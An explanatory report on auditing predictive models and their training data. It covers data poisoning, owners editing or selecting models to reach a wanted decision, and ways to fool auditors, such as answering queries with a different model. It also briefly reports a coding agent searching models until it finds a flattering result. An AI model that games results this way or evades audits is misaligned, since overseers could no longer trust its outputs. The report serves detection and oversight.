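The agencies acknowledge that metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true". They recommend also comparing the content with other sources, a check that signatures cannot provide. But the certification covers only known problems, so an honest supplier could certify a file that someone else had poisoned without the supplier's knowledge. The document is also advisory, and it contains no figures on how many organisations follow it.

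Dataset documentation is an older and simpler practice. A datasheet describes why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. A data statement gives similar information about a collection of text, including who wrote and labelled it. A reader could learn from a datasheet that a set of loan records came from 50 brokers between 2019 and 2024. But the datasheet would not normally identify which broker supplied each loan, so a developer couldn't use it to filter records by broker or cap each broker's contribution.

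Datasets often lack even basic documentation. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,858 text datasets used to train language models. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% had no stated licence, and 66% of the licences checked on one site, Hugging Face, were in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen. Checking the original sources reduced the share without a licence to 30%. The audit mainly concerns legal permission to use text, and loan or patient files may be better documented. But it attributes the problem to people repeatedly repackaging datasets without passing on the details, which could affect any data that change hands.

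Standards for provenance were still taking shape in 2026:

- OASIS, a consortium for open standards, announced a draft of a general metadata format on 13 May. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to respond.
- ISO/IEC 5181 (2026), a general security standard for data provenance, reached its final draft in July.
- ISO 23494-1 (2026) and ISO 23494-2 (2026), for biological material and the data derived from it, came out in June. They require unbroken chains of provenance and are the most relevant to a hospital.

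A common format for provenance records would help a lender combine files from 50 brokers without translating each broker's notes. OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes metadata for databases, tables and columns, but a lender whose table mixes loans from many brokers needs provenance for each row.

### Privacy and cost

Provenance can make people easier to identify. A patient record without a name may be anonymous if it gives only an age band and a diagnosis, but probably isn't if it also gives the clinic, the doctor and the minute of the blood test. The owner can reduce this risk by replacing the suppliers' names with codes and letting only a few people see the key. The filter and the cap work just as well with codes.

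Hashes can also reveal private data. Someone who knows everything in a borrower's record except whether she repaid could hash both possible versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. Other methods can prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one that can prove a decision tree's training met a fairness requirement while keeping both the tree and the records confidential. The paper adds that proofs about training are much harder than proofs about single predictions.

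A permanent log also conflicts with a patient's right to have data deleted. The usual compromise is to keep the records elsewhere and log only a hash of each record combined with a random number. If the owner later deletes a record and its random number, the remaining hash reveals nothing useful. But nobody can then retrain the model on exactly the data the published root covers.

An ordinary computer can hash a million loan records in seconds, but recording hashes on a public blockchain costs more. Registering one hash in *Attestream* costs about 177,000 gas, the unit in which such networks charge for computation. At that rate, registering 10,000 loans separately would cost 1.77 billion gas, while registering a single Merkle root for all of them would cost 177,000.

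Most of the expense is likely to come from work that software can't do, such as verifying 50 companies, replacing lost keys, and checking stated incomes against bank statements. A large bank can spread that cost over many loans, but a small clinic might stop contributing records, which would leave less data about its patients for training the model.

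## Auditing the data and the training run

Provenance records mainly help the owner of a model. A regulator, a court or another outsider first has to obtain something to check, and what it obtains decides which manipulations it can find. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, rank audits in this way and distinguish two things an owner might do. It can edit a model, changing the numbers by hand after training. Or it can train many models of about the same accuracy and select the one that gives the answer it wants. (Chou and colleagues call these hard and soft manipulation.)

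In the table, the first four rows for edited and selected models follow their ranking. The other entries follow from the earlier discussion of false and omitted records.

| The auditor receives | Edited model | Selected model | False records | Omitted true records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | No | No | If the owner lists its exclusions |
| Query access too | No | No | No | If the owner lists its exclusions |
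| Training data and code too | Yes | No | If they stand out | If the file predates the exclusions |
| A plan registered in advance too | Yes | Yes | If they stand out | If the plan fixed the exclusions |
| Only an independent sample | No | No | If they shift a large group's figures | If they shift a large group's figures |

### Documents and queries

Reading documents is the easiest way to learn about a curator's choices. A lender's documents may show that its data starts just after a recession, or that "repaid" means no missed payment in the first year. But the lender writes them, and it can describe an edit as "post-processing" and a search for a model that suits it as "model search". Chou and colleagues assume that owners avoid outright lies because of the penalties for false statements. This is plausible for a large bank, but less so for a small firm that could close down.

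With query access, the auditor can also submit invented applicants and see the decisions. The lender's points card has four yes-or-no questions, so 16 queries, one for each combination of answers, reveal every decision the card can make. Such queries could show that a model depends on postcode. They don't show how the rule came about, though, because edited and selected models' decisions are as consistent as any other model's.

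The owner could also answer the auditor's queries with one model and use another on real applicants. The auditor can guard against this by comparing the answers with a random sample of past decisions, provided the auditor picks the sample.

### How much can an owner change?

Chou and colleagues tested edited and selected models on the COMPAS data on reoffending, census data on income, and two credit data sets. By editing a model, they could reverse almost any single decision while keeping the model's error within 1% of the best model's.

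Selection is less powerful but harder to detect. Chou and colleagues trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models for each data set and counted the people for whom at least one model within 1% of the best gave the opposite decision. They made up 38% of people in COMPAS, 13% in the larger credit data set and 49% in the smaller one. An auditor can narrow the choice by requiring good results on several measures, including how well the model ranks people, whether its probabilities match the actual rates, and whether different groups get favourable decisions about equally often. These requirements lowered the shares to 23%, 9% and 35%.

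The same methods can change an estimate about a whole population. Chou and colleagues used records of California wildfires to estimate how much of the risk of extreme fire growth is due to climate change. The standard measure is

$$\text{FAR} = 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of extreme growth on a fire day today and $p_1$ is the probability in a simulated pre-industrial climate. Extreme growth occurred on 2.1% of the fire days, and the reference model put the pre-industrial figure at about 1.4%, which gives a FAR of 0.32. Both editing and selection could push the estimate below zero, as if warming had made such fires less likely. When the models had to do well on several measures, neither could reverse the sign, but selection could still bring the estimate close to zero. A company facing a lawsuit over fire damage would have an obvious interest in that.

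One might hope to settle such disputes by comparing the two sides' models. An algorithm called Reconcile finds the cases on which two models disagree and corrects whichever model fits the actual outcomes worse there. It settled most disagreements in favour of the reference model. On the COMPAS data, however, the reversed decision survived for 31% of defendants when the opposing model was the one most hostile to the reference decision, compared with 7.5% for a randomly chosen opponent. (The comparison is somewhat unequal, since a random opponent often agreed with the reference model from the start.)

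### Do these results apply to readable models?

None of the models in these experiments was readable. The edited ones were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. The COMPAS model had 24,000 trees with 616,100 leaves in total, although the defendants fell into only 2,164 groups that the model could tell apart. Chou and colleagues prove that an owner can change any person's score without changing anyone else's only if the model has at least roughly as many adjustable numbers as there are distinguishable groups of people.

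The lender's points card doesn't meet that condition. It has four point values and a threshold for 16 kinds of applicant, so no edit can change one kind's total alone. But a decision changes only when a total crosses the threshold. The applicant the lender refused at the beginning had savings above 5,000 and scored exactly 3 points. If somebody changes the points for those savings from −2 to −3, she scores 2 and gets the loan. The edit lowers the totals of all eight kinds of applicant with savings above 5,000, but it changes the decision only for her kind.

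A single tree does meet the condition, because each leaf has its own value, but changing that value affects everyone in the leaf. Switching the leaf of 40 borrowers from "refuse" to "lend" adds four errors, since 22 of them defaulted and 18 repaid. If the tree makes 2,000 errors on 10,000 loans, four more raise the error count by 0.2%, which no test of overall accuracy would pick up. Editing a readable model is therefore less precise than editing a boosted one, but about as hard to detect from outside.

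Selection probably works here too, at least for some data, since researchers have found an enormous number of near-optimal trees for COMPAS. But not every dataset has such close alternatives. In the example with 100 applicants, the postcode tree makes 24 errors and the income tree makes 20, so a tolerance of 1% or even 5% would exclude the postcode tree. An owner who commits to the provably best tree also has fewer settings to adjust, but can still choose the records, the features, the label and the penalty on leaves. Nobody appears to have measured how many decisions an owner could reverse through these choices.

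### Refitting the model

An auditor with the training data and code can retrain the model and compare the result with the published version. Retraining a readable model usually takes seconds or minutes, and the result should match exactly if the owner has recorded the software version, the order of the records, any random numbers, and the rule for breaking ties. The comparison exposes an edited card, because retraining gives −2 for savings and the published card has −3.

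For some models the auditor doesn't even need the owner's code. The residuals of a least-squares fit have to cancel out against every feature. With the five records on a line of slope 1, suppose the owner publishes a slope of 0.8. The sum of each $x$ times its residual is then

$$\sum_i x_i\,(y_i - 0.8\,x_i) = 0.2 \times 10 = 2$$

when it should be zero, so the published line can't be the least-squares fit to those records. Similarly, an auditor of a greedy tree can recalculate the gain of every possible question at each split. With provably optimal trees, several may tie for the best, in which case the auditor should check that the published tree is one of them and that the owner followed its stated rule for choosing.

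A refit that matches the published model shows that the model follows from the data, but it is no evidence that the data are sound. An auditor who refits the model to the file of 100 applicants, with its three flipped labels, gets exactly the published postcode tree.

A match also does not prove that the owner used this particular file, because an enormous number of files lead to the same short tree. Chou and colleagues similarly point out that a proof of training establishes only that such a training run is possible, and that the developer still supplies the data. If the owner published a hash of the file beforehand, substituting another file is much harder.

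The auditor can still use the file for purposes besides the refit, such as running the filters and removal analyses described earlier and seeing which leaves depend on only a few records or a single supplier.

### Large models

Exact refitting is impractical for large neural networks because a full training run costs too much to repeat, and small differences between chips mean that two runs never give quite the same weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the goal for such cases as a proof of training data, a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a model.

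The developer hands over a transcript, which consists of the data in the order of use, the code, and copies of the weights that it saved along the way, called checkpoints. The auditor reruns the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the result $\hat W_i$ with the claimed checkpoint $W_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}$$

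The denominator is the average distance the weights moved in that stretch. If they moved 10 units both times and the two end points are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%, which chip noise might explain. An error near 100% would suggest that the developer made up the checkpoint.

Rerunning even a few stretches is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test based on memory. Just after a network has trained on a record, it predicts that record better than similar records it has never seen. The test subtracts the loss on the record from the average loss on unseen ones:

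$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen records} - L(d, W)$$

This difference should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have trained on the record. If it doesn't for a whole batch of records, the developer probably skipped them. On two language models of that time, the methods detected a wide variety of faked transcripts, and the least demanding version added 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

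*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using an older checkpoint method to let a trust that lends out data verify that a developer had not first trained the model on other data. The paper acknowledges that developers may be unwilling to hand over the checkpoints because they contain the commercially valuable weights.

Choi and colleagues say that their methods come without proof and will almost certainly miss a change to only a few records, which is a serious gap for data poisoning. Readable models have an advantage here. The memory test would be useless on a five-row card, because the card retains almost no information about any one borrower, but an auditor can refit the card exactly and check the hash of every record.

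### A plan registered in advance

Refitting can't expose a selected model, because the owner really did train it from the disclosed data with the disclosed code. The auditor would need to know about the models the owner threw away. If the owner has to register a plan before it starts, the auditor can check that the final model is the one the plan leads to. A lender's plan would have to fix:

- the source and period of the records, and the rules for leaving any out
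- the outcome label and the candidate features
- the model family and the settings to try
- how the lender will choose among the results, such as the lowest error on held-back loans, with ties going to the tree with fewer leaves

This also prevents much of the manipulation a curator could do with true records. A lender that excludes loans above a limit can no longer try several limits and keep the most convenient one, because the plan specifies the limit. The plan doesn't stop a broker from inventing incomes, and it doesn't correct bad choices written into it. For example, if it defines the label as default in the first year, loans with low initial payments will still look safe.

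A plan that a lender writes after exploring its loan file proves very little, and the lender may have had that file for years. The auditor can give more weight to a plan written before the data existed, such as one for loans whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Chou and colleagues recommend registration mainly for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a trial, where it takes little effort. Drug trials are already registered, but Chou and colleagues found no law or other rule among those they reviewed that requires registration for predictive models. They also see it as protection against a newer problem, in which an automated coding agent told to improve a result searches through models until it finds a flattering one, though nobody intended to cheat.

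Lenders update their models continually, so a plan would soon be out of date. For such models, Chou and colleagues propose that the owner keep every dated version so that a court can judge a contested decision by the version used to make it. Otherwise, a lender could answer a complaint about a March refusal with a card it selected in June to justify that refusal.

### Comparing the data with an independent sample

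All the checks so far rely on data from the owner. An auditor can also collect its own and compare. Suppose the disclosed file puts the default rate of a group at 30%, and a fresh random sample of 400 people from the same group finds 36%. If the disclosed rate were right, the sample would miss it by a typical distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{400}} = 0.023$$

The gap of 0.06 is 2.6 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in fewer than one sample in 100.

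This calculation treats the disclosed 30% as exact, which is reasonable if it comes from many thousands of records. If it comes from only 400, its own sampling error reduces the gap to 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence. An auditor who compares many groups should also expect false alarms. With 50 unrelated groups and unmanipulated data, the chance of at least one gap of 2.6 standard errors or more is over a third.

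A real gap can also have an innocent explanation. The borrowers in the fresh sample may have taken out their loans in a worse year. The lender's file contains only people it approved, so a sample of all applicants, followed up through other lenders, would show more defaults. The comparison shows that the file doesn't represent the group, but somebody still has to find out why.

The auditor has to draw its own sample of the records. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that an owner who chooses which records to publish can make an unfair model look fair in a way that is hard to detect.

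Fresh samples are much less useful for small groups. Relabelling three loans in the leaf of 40 lowered its default rate from 55% to 47.5%. To detect that gap at 2.6 standard errors, the auditor would need about 300 new borrowers with a missed payment and little in savings, but a random sample of 400 of the lender's customers would contain only one or two such borrowers. Even with 300, the auditor couldn't conclude much, because a default rate based on 40 loans is imprecise.

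Checking the disclosed records against the original paperwork works better in this case. Forty bank statements would expose all three false labels, but the auditor has to know which forty to check. A random sample of 400 of the 10,000 loans would have only a 12% chance of including any of the three. If a broker had falsified 200 loans, a sample of that size would include about eight of them. Random checks therefore work well against large-scale manipulation. To catch targeted attacks, the auditor needs to check the leaves where a few records decide the outcome, and a readable tree lets the auditor list those leaves. Paperwork checks can't find loans that the curator left out, so the auditor may need both methods.

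### What detection costs

Owners resist giving auditors access, partly to protect trade secrets, so it matters whether more data or computing power could compensate for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as automated auditors and varied their access, data and computing power. None of the tasks involves poisoned training data, but two are relevant to the kind of classifiers lenders use.

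In one task, where the auditor estimates the difference between two groups' average predictions, the amount of data mattered most. With a reasonably large auditing network, going from 4 queries to 100 lowered the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's inner layers lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that this difference depends only on the model's outputs, so the main limit is how many outputs the auditor sees. By the usual formula, if about half of applicants are approved, measuring a difference in approval rates to within 5 percentage points takes around 770 applicants from each group, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

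In the other task, the developer sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor has to spot the false answers. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Each further level of access to the model's workings tended to help. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

| Task | What helped most | What helped little |
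|---|---|---|
| Difference between two groups | More queries and a larger auditing network | Access to the model's inner layers |
| False answers to queries | Access to the model's inner layers | More than about 100 queries, a larger auditing network |

These figures come from artificial data with five features, and Goyal and colleagues trained the auditing networks on more than a thousand models for which they knew the right answer, a collection that a real auditor doesn't have. The published comparisons between resources are also optimistic because they show the best of 64 attempts. The numbers seem less trustworthy than the overall pattern, which is that extra queries can replace access when the question is about outputs but not when it is about the owner's honesty.

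If the model is a points card, most of this work is unnecessary. Anybody who has the card can calculate the right answer to every query, so a single wrong answer exposes the owner. The auditor can also apply the card to any number of applicants, so the hard part is finding reliable data about people.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for credit scoring, hiring and some criminal justice decisions. Two of its articles apply directly to training data.

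Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to train, validate and test them on data that meet certain quality criteria. According to the security company SOCRadar, these criteria cover data provenance, checks for bias and a search for gaps. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps this duty, along with a lighter one for systems that don't learn from data, for which only the test data must meet the criteria. A scorecard would probably fall under the lighter duty if a committee of doctors chose its points by judgement, but would fall under the full duty if the same points came from patient records.

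Article 15(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Technical measures must include, "where appropriate", steps to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the article's term for attacks that manipulate the training data.

An intruder who edits a lender's file clearly counts as an unauthorised third party. It is harder to decide whether a broker does if he is entitled to submit loan records but invents the incomes. A curator who leaves out true records on the owner's behalf seems not to qualify. However, the sentence on poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker has to be, so a court could read it more widely. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that critics have found the Act's terminology imprecise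 and that its rules on robustness and cybersecurity have received little attention. Article 10 may work better against curators, because it concerns the quality of the data regardless of who corrupted it.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. This can happen when a lender retrains its scorecard on loans that the scorecard itself approved.

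None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 unchanged, but it lets a high-risk system meet that article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions of the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products.

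### Guidance for banks in the United States

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) for American banks replaced a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

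Several recommendations in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* would help against data poisoning, although the document never mentions it. It recommends critically testing the quality and relevance of data, checking how developers selected it, and using objective experts with enough independence and standing to challenge a model and get it changed. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. This could eventually expose a manipulated scorecard that approves bad borrowers, but would rarely expose one that refuses good borrowers, since nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

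The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Using a points card takes only simple arithmetic, but a card derived from a regression is based on statistical theory, so it should count as a model. A bank that treated it as a spreadsheet would skip these checks for the kind of model whose data an auditor could check most easily.

The guidance allows for cases where a bank never receives the code or training data for a vendor's model. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand how the vendor developed the model, including the data used, and monitor its results. In practice, such a bank has only documents and query access, which aren't enough for an auditor to detect an edited model.

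The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, standards and guidance documents, which they found with the help of a language model and then read themselves. In most of the fields they covered, the model's owner must provide documents, and a regulator or court can obtain the data or code only on request or in some cases. The US bank guidance provides only for the bank's own review, while EU rules on the models banks use to set their capital let supervisors, in some cases, obtain enough to rerun the training. An Idaho statute on risk scores for bail is the only law on their list that guarantees access to both a model and its training data.
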